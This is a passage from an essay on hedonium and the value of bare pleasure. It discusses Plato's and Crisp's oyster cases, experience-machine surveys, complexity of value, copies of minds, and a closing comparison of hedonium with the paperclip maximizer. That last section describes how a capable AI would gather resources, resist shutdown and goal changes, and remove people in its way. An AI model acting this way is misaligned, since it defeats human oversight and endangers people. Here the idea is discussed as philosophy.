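where P is pleasure, K knowledge, A achievement, F friendship and U autonomy, and d is the small value of a unit of pleasure on its own. If d is 0.01, the uniform future scores 1 and the varied future 4.01. If d is 0.1, the scores are 10 and 4.1. The ranking changes when d is about 0.04, so a critic who concedes that mindless pleasure has "a little" value may have conceded enough for hedonium to win. Setting d very low protects the critic's ranking, but it also makes a baby's pleasure count for almost nothing.

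Hooker suggests that passive pleasures may be "lexically inferior" to other goods, meaning that no amount of them is worth choosing over a significant amount of knowledge or friendship. On this view, Ajay's drink still has a small value, but the varied future is better than any amount of bliss. If this ranking also applies to gambles, however, a one-in-a-billion chance of the varied future is better than certain bliss for trillions of subjects.

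Hurka doubts that combinations have all the value that hybrid theorists attribute to them. He imagines Tiger Woods playing golf only for the money while enjoying the sunshine and much else in his life. On a radical hybrid theory, his excellent golf adds nothing to his well-being, and he would be just as well off earning the same money by counting blades of grass. Hurka finds this hard to accept. He thinks a hybrid theorist can allow for physical pleasures, such as eating chocolate, by listing pleasure as a separate good and adding its value to that of the combinations. But once plain pleasure is a separate good, the uniform future regains its 100 units unless a cap or a balancing rule limits them.

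Hurka also argues that pleasure in something worthwhile can be good even when the object does not exist. Aristotle's beliefs about motion were largely false, but if he took pleasure in what he thought was his knowledge of it, the pleasure was a fitting response to knowledge and, in Hurka's view, significantly good. A designer could exploit this by building units that each delight in wrongly believing they have understood the laws of nature. Under Kagan's formula, they would gain nothing from this pleasure, because their lives do not contain the knowledge. On Hurka's argument, they would have a substantial good, but they would need minds able to form ideas about physics, and the extra resources for such minds would reduce the number of units.

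## What the oyster and the experience machine show about bare pleasure

Most theories that rank hedonium low depend on a judgement that pleasure is worth little when nothing accompanies it. Philosophers usually defend that judgement with imaginary cases. In the cases closest to hedonium, someone considers living like a shellfish. Robert Nozick's experience machine is more famous, and several researchers have tested people's reactions to it. But we learn less about hedonium from it, because the machine's users keep a rich inner life.

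### The mollusc and the oyster

In Plato's *Philebus*, Protarchus says he would gladly spend his whole life enjoying the greatest pleasures. Socrates asks him to imagine doing so without intelligence, memory, knowledge or true opinion. Protarchus would not know whether he was enjoying himself. He would forget each pleasure as it passed, could not form the belief that he was having one now, and could not work out that he would have more later. Socrates compares this to the life of a mollusc or an oyster, and Protarchus is lost for words.

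Socrates grants that the mollusc feels pleasure, which Feldman might deny, and asks whether anyone would choose its life. He then describes a life of perfect intelligence without any pleasure, and Protarchus rejects that too. The dialogue therefore supports Crisp's doubts about the pleasureless novelist as much as doubts about bliss units.

One weakness of the case is that Protarchus starts with a mind and loses it, which he might reasonably regard as a kind of death. A bliss unit has no earlier self to lose. Comparing two complete lives avoids this problem.

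The Cambridge philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart compared two lives in *The Nature of Existence* (1927). One has knowledge, virtue, love and pleasure, and lasts a million years. The other is "oyster-like", with very little consciousness and slightly more pleasure than pain. Each hour of the oyster-like life has a small positive value, so McTaggart concluded that it would be the more valuable life if it lasted long enough. He expected some moralists to find this repugnant, but he thought they were assuming without proof that quality matters immeasurably more than quantity.

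Crisp's version, in *Mill on Utilitarianism* (1997), makes McTaggart's conclusion harder to accept. An angel offers a soul waiting to be born either the life of the composer Joseph Haydn, who is successful, cheerful and popular and dies at 77, or the life of an oyster. The oyster feels only a mild pleasure, like floating very drunk in a warm bath, but the angel will make its life as long as the soul likes. Suppose Haydn has 10 units of pleasure a year and the oyster 0.01. Haydn's total is 770, which the oyster passes after 77,000 years. A hedonist who adds up pleasure must recommend the oyster, but most people would choose Haydn however long the oyster lived.

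The oyster's mild pleasure resembles what Trammell's robots would produce, except that one subject has all of it. A hedonist thinks it makes no difference whether the pleasure is in one life or spread across many. But someone who caps the value of pleasure within each life can prefer Haydn's life to the oyster's without thinking that a trillion separate bliss units have little value.

People may favour Haydn's life partly because his music gave pleasure to millions. If nobody else had ever heard it, his life would seem less enviable, but probably still much better than the oyster's.

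### Mill's higher pleasures

Critics have long complained that hedonism is a philosophy fit for pigs. Bramble, in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, counts this among the three objections that mainly explain why hedonism has so few defenders today. John Stuart Mill answered it in *Utilitarianism* (1861) by arguing that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity. For Mill, one pleasure is higher than another if nearly everyone who knows both prefers it and would not give it up for any amount of the other they are capable of enjoying. He thought that the pleasures of the intellect, imagination and moral feeling pass this test, and concluded that it is better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied.

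If the higher pleasures are better only because they are more pleasant, Mill is still a hedonist, but quality is then a kind of quantity. A unit of higher pleasure would be worth some number q of units of the oyster's kind, and in the illustrative numbers, the varied future's single unit of pleasure would outweigh the uniform future's 100 only if q were above 100. If the higher pleasures are instead better because they are nobler or use more of the mind, then something besides pleasantness makes an experience good for us, which a complete hedonist cannot accept.

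Mill could also hold that no amount of the lower pleasures is as enjoyable as some amount of the higher ones, as Crisp suggests about lemonade and *Pride and Prejudice*. Mill's distinction would then let hedonists answer the oyster objection, but they would have to stop measuring pleasure in simple units of bliss.

His test is also hard to apply to a bliss unit. The judges must know both pleasures, but anyone who had spent time as an oyster would remember nothing about it. They also refuse only amounts of lower pleasure that a human could experience, so their refusal is no guide to amounts that would take a galaxy of machines to produce.

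### Nozick's experience machine

Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagines neuropsychologists who can give you any experience you desire. You would think and feel that you were writing a great novel or making a friend while floating in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. Nozick asks whether you should plug in for life, with your experiences programmed in advance. You would come out briefly every two years to choose the next set.

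He revised the story in 1989 to remove some distractions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* quotes the new version, in which friendly beings from another galaxy provide the machines, other people can use them too, and you forget that you plugged in.

Most people say they would refuse the experience machine, but people can value things that have no value, so their refusal does not prove that contact with reality is good for us. The encyclopedia describes the argument against hedonism as an inference to the best explanation, in which reality matters to so many people because it is good in itself. A hedonist can respond by finding a better explanation of the refusals.

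The machine changes what causes your experiences but not what they are like. Refusing it is evidence against any theory on which only experience matters, including Bramble's "experience requirement", which says that something can benefit or harm a being only if it affects how that being's experience feels. Choosing Haydn's life over the oyster's is compatible with that requirement, because the two lives feel very different. Someone could consistently enter the machine and reject hedonium if they think wonder, understanding and the feeling of being loved are worth more than the pleasure they contain. Evidence that people would enter the machine therefore gives hedonium little support.

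### What people choose

In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed Nozick's question by asking whether people would leave an experience machine they were already in. *The Nature, Value and Paradoxes of Pleasure* (Buscicchi 2021) reprints one of his scripts, in which a man comes to your door and explains that someone plugged your brain into the machine by mistake. You can stay connected and forget the conversation, or return to your real life as an inmate of a maximum security prison in West Virginia. In another version, you are really a multimillionaire artist in Monaco.

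In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), Weijers tested Nozick's own scenario and several variants on first-year students of marketing and philosophy. In his preferred variant, a stranger named Boris has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and had nearly all his most enjoyable experiences in the machine. Participants said which life would be best for Boris from now on, ignoring the effects on anyone else. In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (2017), Rowland then changed the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way.

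In *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) asked American adults to imagine that in 2062 they are offered a permanent place in a machine. Some also read that all their family and friends had already entered their own machines.

| Choice | Participants | Favoured the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Nozick's original offer | 79 | 16% |
| Stay in the machine, or return to prison | 24 | 87% |
| Stay in the machine, or return to riches in Monaco | 24 | 50% |
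| Boris, much happier in the machine | 77 | 55% |
| Boris, equally happy either way | 81 | 10% |
| The offer in 2062 | 140 | 42% |
| The offer in 2062, after family and friends have entered | 101 | 68% |

(Rowland gives 82 participants for the happier Boris, but the reported 54.5 per cent fits 42 of the 77 in Weijers's notes.)

De Brigard's groups were small, and a result of 50 per cent from 24 people is compatible with a true figure from about 31 to 69 per cent. Basil Smith tried a similar reversal in 2011 on a broader sample from two countries. In his version people would have to start a new life in reality, and 71 per cent chose the machine. In De Brigard's study, 59 per cent chose it when he told students only that their real life was nothing like the one they knew. Smith's result makes it less likely that De Brigard's findings were peculiar to a few students.

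### Status quo bias, disbelief and friendship

De Brigard's explanation is status quo bias, an inappropriate preference for things to stay as they are. People want to stay in the life they think or imagine they already have, whether in reality or in a machine. The Monaco case supports this explanation, because reality offers both truth and great pleasure, but half the students still turned it down. In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) again argues that status quo bias and risk aversion may explain the reluctance to plug in.

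Status quo bias is probably only part of the explanation. In Weijers's experiments, support for the machine rose by about 40 percentage points between Nozick's story and the happier Boris. Removing other distractions from the story accounted for 16 points, asking about a stranger for 12, and splitting the stranger's past between the two lives for another 12. Only the last change targets the status quo alone, though people may also be less attached to a stranger's present life than to their own. An earlier round with slightly different wording also found a 12-point effect from splitting the stranger's past.

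Smith doubts that the preference is a bias, since it can be rational to hold on to people and places one values. Weijers (2019), in *There's No Place Like Home*, compares this kind of attachment with status quo bias as an explanation. When family and friends had already left reality, the share favouring the machine rose from 42 to 68 per cent. Much of what looks like attachment to reality may therefore be attachment to particular people. This counts against Nozick's emphasis on reality, but it does not support the case for hedonium, because a bliss unit would have no friends or family, real or simulated.

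Another explanation is that people do not believe the story. Weijers found that 34 per cent of those who refused Nozick's offer gave reasons that conflicted with its terms, such as a fear that the machine would malfunction. He thought another 10 per cent had imagined horrors that were not in the story. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that some of these people only called the machine unnatural, which is close to one of Nozick's own reasons for refusing.

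Disbelief alone cannot explain why most participants refused the machine. Of Weijers's 79 participants, 66 refused. If we discard 44 per cent of the refusals but keep everyone who accepted, 37 people still refuse and 13 accept, so about 74 per cent refuse. Training in philosophy does not seem to make people better at following the thought experiment's rules. According to the encyclopedia, *The experience machine and the expertise defense* (Löhr 2018) found failures of imagination in 46 per cent of the philosophers who chose reality and 39 per cent of the laypeople who did.

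Rowland's result seems to favour reality overwhelmingly. He suggests that many people care about both pleasure and reality but give more weight to pleasure. This would explain why most of De Brigard's students preferred the machine to prison but only half preferred it to Monaco. However, Rowland did not give his participants the option of answering that Boris's two lives would be equally good. He replies that only one of the 73 who chose reality said in their explanation that it made no difference.

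Buscicchi identifies a deeper difficulty, the "freebie problem". When both lives are equally pleasant, choosing the real one means giving up no pleasure, so even someone who is 99 per cent sure of hedonism should choose it in case reality matters. Rowland's figure therefore shows that people think reality might be worth something, but not how much pleasure they would give up for it. In the illustrative numbers, choosing the varied future over the uniform one means giving up 99 units of pleasure.

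Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) replaced the machine with a pill. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 29 per cent of their participants accepted the machine and 53 per cent accepted the pill. A pill is more familiar than a tank with electrodes, so people may fear it less. It also leaves the user's perception of the world intact, which removes much of what Nozick was asking about. Those who accepted it were choosing to feel better while keeping their own lives, memories and relationships.

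### A machine that gives only pleasure

In *The Universal pure pleasure machine*, Inglis (2021) points out that Nozick's machine and its variants offer far more than pleasure. A user might even be able to pursue truth or beauty inside one. Inglis instead described a future in which every sentient being is connected to a machine that produces a constant heroin-like high and no virtual world. She asked participants at a Chinese university whether this was a good future that we should desire to achieve, and only 5.3 per cent said yes.

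This experiment is the closest to hedonium, and its result is very lopsided. But everyone in her scenario gives up an existing life, so a participant could object to that loss and still think new bliss units would be good. The question also combines whether the future is good with whether we should aim for it. Someone who considers it half as good as the best possible future might answer no, just like someone who considers it worthless.

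Status quo bias may also contribute, because nobody in the story starts out connected. It would help to test this with a reversed story, in which bliss units already fill the universe and someone proposes dismantling them to make room for people with friends and projects. Status quo bias would not explain why a person favours that proposal.

### Intensity, boredom and very large numbers

Hedonists can also argue that our reactions to bare pleasure are unreliable because we may be unable to imagine how intense it would be. Few of us have felt anything close to the greatest pleasure a brain can produce, and an engineered mind might feel something much stronger. This is a serious objection to the *Philebus* and to Inglis's experiment, since both involve intense pleasure. It does not affect Crisp's oyster, whose pleasure is mild and easy to imagine. But if Crisp's case avoids this objection only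 because the pleasure is mild, it gives less reason to reject intense hedonium than to reject the mild kind that Trammell thinks might be most efficient.

Boredom may also distort our judgement. We feel restless when we picture ourselves in the warm bath for a million years, but the oyster has no memory of yesterday and cannot tire of anything. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this worry about Inglis's participants. A careful reader of Plato has less reason to imagine boredom, because Socrates explicitly takes away memory, but may still do so. Nozick's machine avoids the problem because it supplies variety. For the oyster, it helps to compare one minute of its pleasure with one minute of equally pleasant absorption in a symphony. A minute is too short for boredom, and many people would still prefer the symphony.

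The reply about very large numbers applies most strongly to McTaggart and Crisp. Nobody can picture a trillion years as distinct from a million, so an oyster's life seems about equally dull at either length. We don't usually trust that sort of impression. A sum of money, for example, can keep growing after we can no longer picture it. If the oyster felt mild pain instead of mild pleasure, many people would think a trillion years of it was terrible, and much worse than a million. If duration counts for pain without thought or memory, they need a reason why it does not count for pleasure of the same kind.

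A hedonist can try to argue for the oyster in small steps. The argument starts with Haydn's life, and each step makes every year 1 per cent less good but doubles the number of years. Each step multiplies the total value by 1.98, so it looks like an improvement. After 1,000 steps, a year is worth less than a 20,000th of one of Haydn's. Anyone who still prefers Haydn's life must reject one of the steps or deny that a series of improvements leads to something better. Mill's defenders might reject the step at which the creature loses the ability to think, though it could lose that ability gradually too.

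But the steps still involve large numbers. After only 30 of them, the life is more than 80 billion years long. If we cannot trust our preference for Haydn over an immensely long-lived oyster, we also cannot trust our impression that doubling 80 billion years makes up for a 1 per cent decline. Neither side can then appeal to how the lives strike us, so both need an argument about how value adds up.

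None of the three replies applies to one version of the case. Suppose the oyster lives the same 77 years as Haydn, with the same amount of pleasure, and nobody else hears Haydn's music. The oyster's pleasure is no more intense than Haydn's, it can't get bored, and the numbers are small. Most people would presumably still choose Haydn's life. But this is another freebie, because a hedonist loses nothing by choosing it. The preference supports the view that something besides pleasure might be good for us, but it doesn't show whether the oyster's life is nearly as good as Haydn's or nearly worthless.

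We can test how much the other goods are worth by increasing the oyster's pleasure by amounts we can still imagine. Suppose someone would choose a life with 1 unit each of pleasure, knowledge, achievement, friendship and autonomy over an oyster's life with 10 units of pleasure. If goods simply add up, each unit of the other four must be worth more than 2.25 units of pleasure. That weight is substantial, but much lower than the 24.75 needed for the varied future to outweigh the uniform one. To establish that higher weight, the person would also have to refuse 100 units of pleasure, and the hedonist can again ask whether they have imagined what they are turning down.

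## Complexity of value and the worth of repeating one good experience

A theory of well-being can settle how much good there is in one bliss unit without settling how good it is to have trillions of identical ones. Critics who expect a universe full of identical bliss units to be nearly worthless often appeal to the complexity of value, the thesis that what is worth having does not reduce to one simple quantity.

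### The thesis that value is fragile

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI, claims in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that a future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that shape it inherit human morality reliably and in detail. He restated this thesis in the title of a later paper, *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures*. He would welcome a future unlike the present, with strange beings whose pleasures he could not understand, but he thinks such a civilization will come about only if something that values it works to create it.

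His best-known example is boredom. A mind with almost all human values, but without our dislike of doing the same thing over and over, would look for the best experience it could produce and replay it everywhere it could reach until the end of time.

The replay results from a trade-off between exploration and exploitation. An agent explores when it tries something new that might be better, and exploits when it uses the best option found so far. Suppose the mind has resources for a billion experiences and has tried a million different ones. Another trial would probably find nothing better and would use resources that could have gone to repeating the current best, so the mind may repeat that best one 999 million times. Boredom makes humans seek novelty for its own sake, even when they are unlikely to find anything better. Yudkowsky thinks this is a peculiarity of our evolution that most possible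 optimizers would lack. A mind might never be certain that it had found the best experience, so it might never stop searching completely. But if the search took only a thousandth of its resources, the future would still be almost uniform.

Yudkowsky describes two other values that a mind might lack. A mind that valued pleasant feelings but not what they are about might feel that it had made a great discovery or helped a friend without doing either. A mind that valued everything except conscious experience might make real discoveries that nobody enjoyed, though he isn't sure such a mind is possible. He thinks that losing any one of several values would ruin the future, though this isn't true of every value. *In Praise of Boredom* puts sympathy, boredom and consciousness at the top of that list.

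Hedonium is conscious, but it repeats one experience and has no contact with anything outside itself. Its designer chooses this repetition, whereas the mind in Yudkowsky's example ends up repeating an experience because its goals are missing something.

Like Crisp's oyster, the minds in the replayed future need not feel bored. The example therefore counts against hedonium only if novelty is valuable for some reason other than preventing boredom.

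### From many values to a poor future

The case against hedonium from complexity has four premises:

1. People value many things for their own sake, and these do not reduce to one.
2. How good a future is depends on what people value, or would value after reflection.
3. These values combine so that the loss of one can destroy most of the total.
4. Hedonium keeps pleasure and leaves out nearly everything else.

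The first premise describes human psychology. The article *Complexity of value* supports it with the philosopher William Frankena's long list of apparent goods. The items don't seem to reduce to each other, and the article argues that no one-page computer program could encode them. It concedes that the complexity thesis can't be definitely established without settling what moral claims are about. They might, for example, be about the values we would hold in reflective equilibrium, after adjusting our judgements until they fit together.

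That concession matters for the second premise. A hedonist can agree that people want everything on Frankena's list but argue, as Sinhababu does, that their belief in the value of most of it is unreliable. Yudkowsky argues that any standard for calling a change an improvement must be physically present in our brains. But the hedonist's standard is in a human brain too, and we can't tell from its location how complicated it is. Reflection might also shorten the list. Someone who refuses to build a simple future today may be right to wait and may still conclude, after a thousand years of thought, that a simple future is best.

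The third premise doesn't follow from the first. Suppose a thousand different goods contribute equally and add up. This theory of value is complex, but losing one good removes only a thousandth of the total. Now suppose there are only two goods, pleasure and freedom, and the value of a future is one multiplied by the other. Losing either good would then leave the future with no value, even though the theory is simple. So evidence that people have many values isn't evidence that value is fragile. Hedonium loses nearly all the goods, but on an additive theory enough pleasure could still make up for them.

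### Multiplying the factors

Moorhouse and MacAskill offer a mathematical model of fragility, in which the value of a future is the product of several independent factors. Each factor is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so its average is 1/2. With five factors, the expected value is

1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/32,

or about 0.03. A future needs only 0.034 to be in the top quarter, while one at the 99.9th percentile scores about 0.48. Half of all futures score below about 0.01.

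One bad factor is enough to ruin an otherwise excellent future. If four factors are at 0.9 and diversity is at 0.01, their average is 0.72 but their product is less than 0.007. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that a future of happy and free clones might fall far short of the ideal in this way.

They support the model with several comparisons. Personal wealth roughly follows the distribution we would expect if many contributing factors were multiplied together, and people who do well on all the factors end up hundreds of times richer than people who do well on most. Someone with good relationships and material comfort but severe depression may have well-being much closer to the median than to that of the best lives. Total utilitarianism is also multiplicative in a sense, because under it a vast population has almost no value if its members are of the wrong kind.

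None of these comparisons shows that a future without diversity is worth almost nothing. The factors that cause wealth may multiply together, but happiness and diversity are supposed to make a future good in themselves. The depressed person's life is a closer comparison, but it shows a large loss rather than a total one. Part of that loss is also lost pleasure, because depression spoils the enjoyment of everything else. Total utilitarianism multiplies the number of lives by their average well-being, but that is the same as adding up the well-being in each life.

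The model, which Moorhouse and MacAskill call a toy model, assumes a particular number of factors, that they are independent, and that each is spread equally between 0 and 1. For hedonium, the most important assumption is that each factor can fall to 0. Suppose that a complete lack of diversity only halves the value of a future. The diversity factor then runs from 0.5 to 1, and a future of clones with the other four factors at 0.9 scores about 0.33. The hedonist and the critic disagree about this lower limit, so their dispute can't be settled with this model. The model does avoid one problem. Multiplying goods within a single life made a baby's pleasure worthless, but in a model of whole futures, that pleasure can add to the happiness of a world where other people supply the freedom and achievement.

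Even someone who rejects hedonism may have to recommend repetition. According to Moorhouse and MacAskill, on any view that makes value proportional to resources, each parcel of resources contributes independently to the total. The best future therefore contains as many copies as possible of whatever arrangement gives the most value per unit of resources. That arrangement might be a moment of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube, or an entire planet with a long history. An objective-list theorist who adds up value this way should want to fill the universe with copies of one excellent planet, including its friendships and discoveries. Anyone who dislikes that plan is objecting to the copying, whether or not they also object to bare pleasure.

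### Whether copies add experience

Multiplying a bliss unit's pleasure by the number of units assumes that a million identical units have a million experiences. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) calls this assumption Duplication. The opposing view, Unification, is that two brains in exactly the same conscious state produce only one experience between them.

Zuboff's *One Self* (1990) defends a view of this kind. He imagines you lying next to an exact duplicate while someone swaps your bodies bit by bit. No single swap seems to move you to the other side, but by the end you seem to have changed places. Zuboff concludes that you had both bodies all along. Bostrom answers that each brain can have its own stream of experience at every stage, whatever we say about who is where.

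His main argument for Duplication is about pain. If Unification is true, copying a brain in severe pain creates no further pain, so a hedonist has no reason to object. It's hard to believe that torturing someone becomes less bad, or harmless, because an exact copy of the victim's brain state exists elsewhere. In an infinite universe, chance processes would almost certainly produce every possible human brain state somewhere, so under Unification nothing we did would add any pain or pleasure. Unification also implies that your brain might start producing experience at 10:32 tonight, when it first enters a state that exists nowhere else, and stop two minutes later. *Functionalism and the Number of Minds* reports the same intuition in favour of Duplication, that copying a mind and its surroundings in a distant part of the universe doubles the number of conscious minds.

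If each of a million identical bliss units has 100 units of pleasure, Unification implies that together they have only 100, instead of 100 million. A designer could avoid most of this loss by making each bliss unit's experience very slightly different. Bostrom's arguments against Unification are also strong enough that a critic of hedonium shouldn't rely on it.

Duplication still requires a way to count copies. Bostrom assumes that a computer running the right program would be conscious, and imagines one built from copper wires. If an engineer splits every wire and component lengthwise and fully insulates the halves, one computer becomes two, with two experiences. Before the insulation goes in, there is only one experience, however thick the wires are. Duplicating each tiny component and rejoining the outputs doesn't add an experience either, because no component is complex enough to have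 one. A designer therefore can't double the pleasure by using thicker wires. If units share most of their machinery, there may also be fewer experiences than units.

### Repeating a pleasure within one life

More experience might not make things proportionally better, even for a hedonist. Bramble holds that what matters for someone's sake is how well their life goes as a whole, and that purely repeated pleasures add nothing to that life because they bring nothing qualitatively new. This helps him answer the complaint that hedonism is a philosophy for pigs, since a pig's mostly repetitive, bodily pleasures add much less to its life than a person's more diverse pleasures add to theirs. The same reply works for Crisp's oyster, whose millionth year of warmth would add nothing to its life.

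Bramble's view is a much weaker objection to hedonium. If each of a million units has its pleasure once and then shuts down, no life contains a repetition, so the total view still values them at 100 million. But if one unit replays the moment a million times within a single life, that life is worth only 100. The same hardware could be doing the same thing in both cases. The difference is whether each replay starts a new life, and it's hard to see what could decide this for a unit without memory or plans.

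In *Non-Repeatable Hedonism Is False*, Timmerman and Pereira (2019) argue that Bramble's condition, which they call the Non-Repetition Requirement, leads to a dilemma. If repeated pains make a life worse but repeated pleasures don't make it better, pleasure and pain differ in a way that is very hard to believe. If repeated pains don't count either, a life of eternal pleasure can be just as good for someone as a life of eternal suffering. Suppose two people have had the same pleasures and pains by age 40, and then one relives the pleasures forever while the other relives the pains. If repeated pleasures and pains don't count, their lives go equally well.

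A hedonist could say instead that repeated pleasures and pains count for less each time but never for nothing. The person reliving the pleasures would then be better off. But the hedonist would still have to explain why the hundredth repetition counts for less than the first when it feels exactly the same.

### Moore's organic wholes

A critic can accept that each pleasure is worth as much as any other and still deny that the value of the whole is the sum of their values. Moore's principle of organic unities, that a whole can differ in value from the sum of its parts, applies to outcomes as well as to single lives. Moore illustrates it with beauty in "The Subject-Matter of Ethics", a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903). A beautiful object that nobody is aware of has little value or none. Being conscious of an object can also have little value, depending on the object. But being conscious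 of a beautiful object has great value, much more than the sum of the two parts' values.

Moore insists that a part has the same value inside a whole as outside it. On his account, the last unit of bliss is as valuable as the first, even if a universe of such units is worth much less than the sum of their values.

The principle allows this verdict but gives no reason to accept it. A whole can also be worth more than the sum of its parts, and someone who admires perfect uniformity might say this of hedonium. A critic needs a separate argument to show that the lack of diversity lowers the total value, and by how much.

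Bliss units in distant galaxies never interact, so it may seem odd to treat them as one whole. Moore anticipates this worry by noting that the parts of a picture need not affect each other for each to be essential to the picture's value. But someone can look at a whole picture, whereas no one could ever survey galaxies too far apart to exchange signals. A critic who values diversity on that scale must therefore think it matters even if nobody appreciates it.

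### One million lives

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on how we count copies. One future contains a million identical bliss units with 100 points of pleasure each. The other contains a million different lives with 1 point each. The example leaves out knowledge, friendship and other goods, so any advantage of the second future comes from diversity alone.

On the total view, the bliss units score 100 million and the varied lives 1 million. Suppose instead that n copies of a life count only as much as √n different lives of the same quality. The bliss units then score 100 × √1,000,000 = 100,000, while the varied lives still score 1 million because none of them is a copy.

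Even under the square-root rule, the bliss units are worth more if each future contains fewer than 10,000 lives. Above that number, the varied lives are worth more, by a margin that grows with the number of lives. A much weaker discount also favours the varied lives if there are enough of them. If n copies count as n to the power 0.9, for example, the ranking changes at 10²⁰ lives, and a universe full of tiny bliss units might well contain more than that. Someone who gives even a little weight to diversity in this way could therefore reject the uniform future.

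But a designer can respond by making several kinds of bliss.

| One million lives | Total view | Square-root rule |
|---|---|---|
| Identical bliss units | 100 million | 100,000 |
| 100 kinds of bliss unit, 10,000 copies of each | 100 million | 1 million |
| Bliss units that are all different | 100 million | 100 million |
| Varied lives, all different | 1 million | 1 million |

A hundred kinds of bliss would match the varied lives, and any more would surpass them. Knowledge and friendship add no value under this rule, so it supports diverse hedonium as readily as diverse human lives. This assumes that adding kinds doesn't reduce pleasure. If it did, the designer would have to balance diversity against the number or intensity of the units.

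Critics will say that bliss units with trivial differences, such as slight differences in warmth, are still copies. The LessWrong post *Complexity based moral values* suggests a way to make this precise. It proposes that we intuitively give several things a moral value close to the sum of their separate values when they share little information, and further below that sum as they share more. Two copies of a person who diverged a few minutes ago would then count for less than two strangers, and a million bliss units that differ only in warmth would count for little more than one.

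The approach also makes the varied lives count for less, because people share most of their biology and many of their experiences. Information alone is also a poor guide to value. Two screens of random static share almost no information, but replacing one with the other does not improve the universe. A critic must therefore say which differences matter. If they are differences in knowledge, love or achievement, the case against hedonium again depends on the value of those goods.

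### The last copy

Under the square-root rule, the first bliss unit adds 100 to the total and the millionth adds only about 0.05, although both feel the same amount of pleasure. This looks unfair to the millionth copy, which is just as conscious as the first. The rule is even harder to accept for pain. If a million identical minds are suffering equally, relieving one of them would seem to matter almost 2,000 times less than relieving a single mind that has no copies.

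Only a critic who rejects welfarism can reply that diversity makes an outcome better without making anyone in it better off. Every bliss unit then keeps its full well-being of 100, and the lack of diversity counts only against the outcome. The critic can also count every copy's pain in full, since few people would think a universe of torment was better if it contained many different kinds of torment.

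The reply removes the insult to the last copy, but it doesn't show that diversity is important enough to change the ranking. The varied lives have 1 million units of well-being and the bliss units have 100 million. If we add the value of diversity to total well-being, the varied lives rank higher only if their diversity is worth more than 99 million units, or 99 times their own well-being.

People can easily overestimate the value of diversity in itself because diversity usually benefits them. They learn from each other and enjoy meeting someone unlike themselves, but a hedonist already counts the pleasure this brings. We can test what diversity is worth by itself by imagining two galaxies that can never communicate. The second galaxy could have the same happy civilization as the first or a different one that is equally happy. Many people would choose the different one, but that choice sacrifices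 no happiness. Fewer people would presumably choose it if everyone in it had to be half as happy.

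## Whether hedonium is a utilitarian paperclip

A paperclip maximizer is an imaginary AI whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom described it in 2003 to show that a very capable machine could be dangerous even if its goal sounded harmless. Even without hating people or being conscious, it would have reason to get rid of them, because they might try to switch it off and their atoms could become paperclips.

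Clark explains in *Instrumental Convergence and Machine Morality, in Washington and Silicon Valley* that almost any sufficiently capable system with a goal would try to gather resources, stay switched on and protect its goal from change. AI researchers call this instrumental convergence. A machine whose goal was to make hedonium would behave the same way. Some critics conclude that anyone who wants to fill the universe with bliss is the same kind of agent as the paperclip maximizer, with a different product.

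### Where the comparison comes from

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes both an AI that makes paperclips and one that makes hedonium. Critics of effective altruism have also compared the two, arguing that the better an agent is at maximizing, the more a small error in its target matters. For example, a universe of binder clips would be a disaster by a paperclip maximizer's standard because it would contain no paperclips.

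Negative utilitarians, who want to minimize suffering, have a different reason for comparing hedonium to paperclips. Their opponents often object that negative utilitarianism recommends killing everyone, since the dead do not suffer. Negative utilitarians reply that classical utilitarianism recommends it too, because the same matter could produce more happiness in another form.

Carlsmith's *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024) gives the fullest version of this comparison. He says the paperclip maximizer looks a lot like a total utilitarian, because both want to cover the universe with one highly optimized pattern. With enough power, the utilitarian would also take apart human bodies, because they produce pleasure very inefficiently. Carlsmith then asks whether it matters "what sort of onium" replaces us. He wants to show that ethics is about more than the best use of matter, and he does not think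 all human values work like the utilitarian's.

Comparing hedonium to paperclips involves three criticisms, each of which could be true without the others: that hedonium is one pattern repeated, that its maker would destroy everyone in the way, and that pleasure is as arbitrary a goal as paperclips.

### One pattern repeated

A future of uniform hedonium repeats one pattern by definition. But a universe of paperclips would hardly be better if every paperclip had a different shape and colour, so repetition is not what makes it worthless. Someone who values variety may still object to identical units of bliss, though a designer could meet that objection by varying the bliss.

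We should also expect repetition from maximizing almost any other good. An objective-list theorist who wanted as much friendship as possible would look for the kind that takes the fewest resources to create, such as pairs of simple minds with strong mutual affection and a few shared memories. An achievement has to be difficult, but a small puzzle is difficult for a weak mind, so to maximize achievement, a designer could build weak minds and give each a puzzle it can only just solve.

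The table shows what 1 million units of resources would buy, with invented numbers.

| Good | Arrangement | Resources for each | Value of each | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendship | Two people who are friends for life | 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 |
| Friendship | Two simple minds with a few shared memories | 2 | 1 | 500,000 |
| Achievement | A scientist who makes a discovery after years of work | 1,000 | 200 | 200,000 |
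| Achievement | A weak mind that solves one small puzzle | 1 | 1 | 1,000,000 |

The theorist would prefer a lifelong friendship only if it were worth more than 500. The theorist can say that a few shared memories are not enough for friendship, or agree with Hurka that long and complex achievements are worth more. Either reply makes the best pattern larger, but the best future still consists of as many copies of that pattern as possible.

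If goods had diminishing returns, the best future would contain a few more patterns. Suppose the value of a future is √F + √A, where F is the total amount of friendship and A the total amount of achievement, and each unit of either takes 1 unit of resources to produce. With 100 units of resources, a future with only friendship scores 10, while an even split scores √50 + √50, or about 14.1, so the best future would contain two patterns. A theorist who wants much more diversity than this has to value diversity itself, as Yudkowsky does when he includes novelty among the things worth having.

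### Destroying everyone in the way

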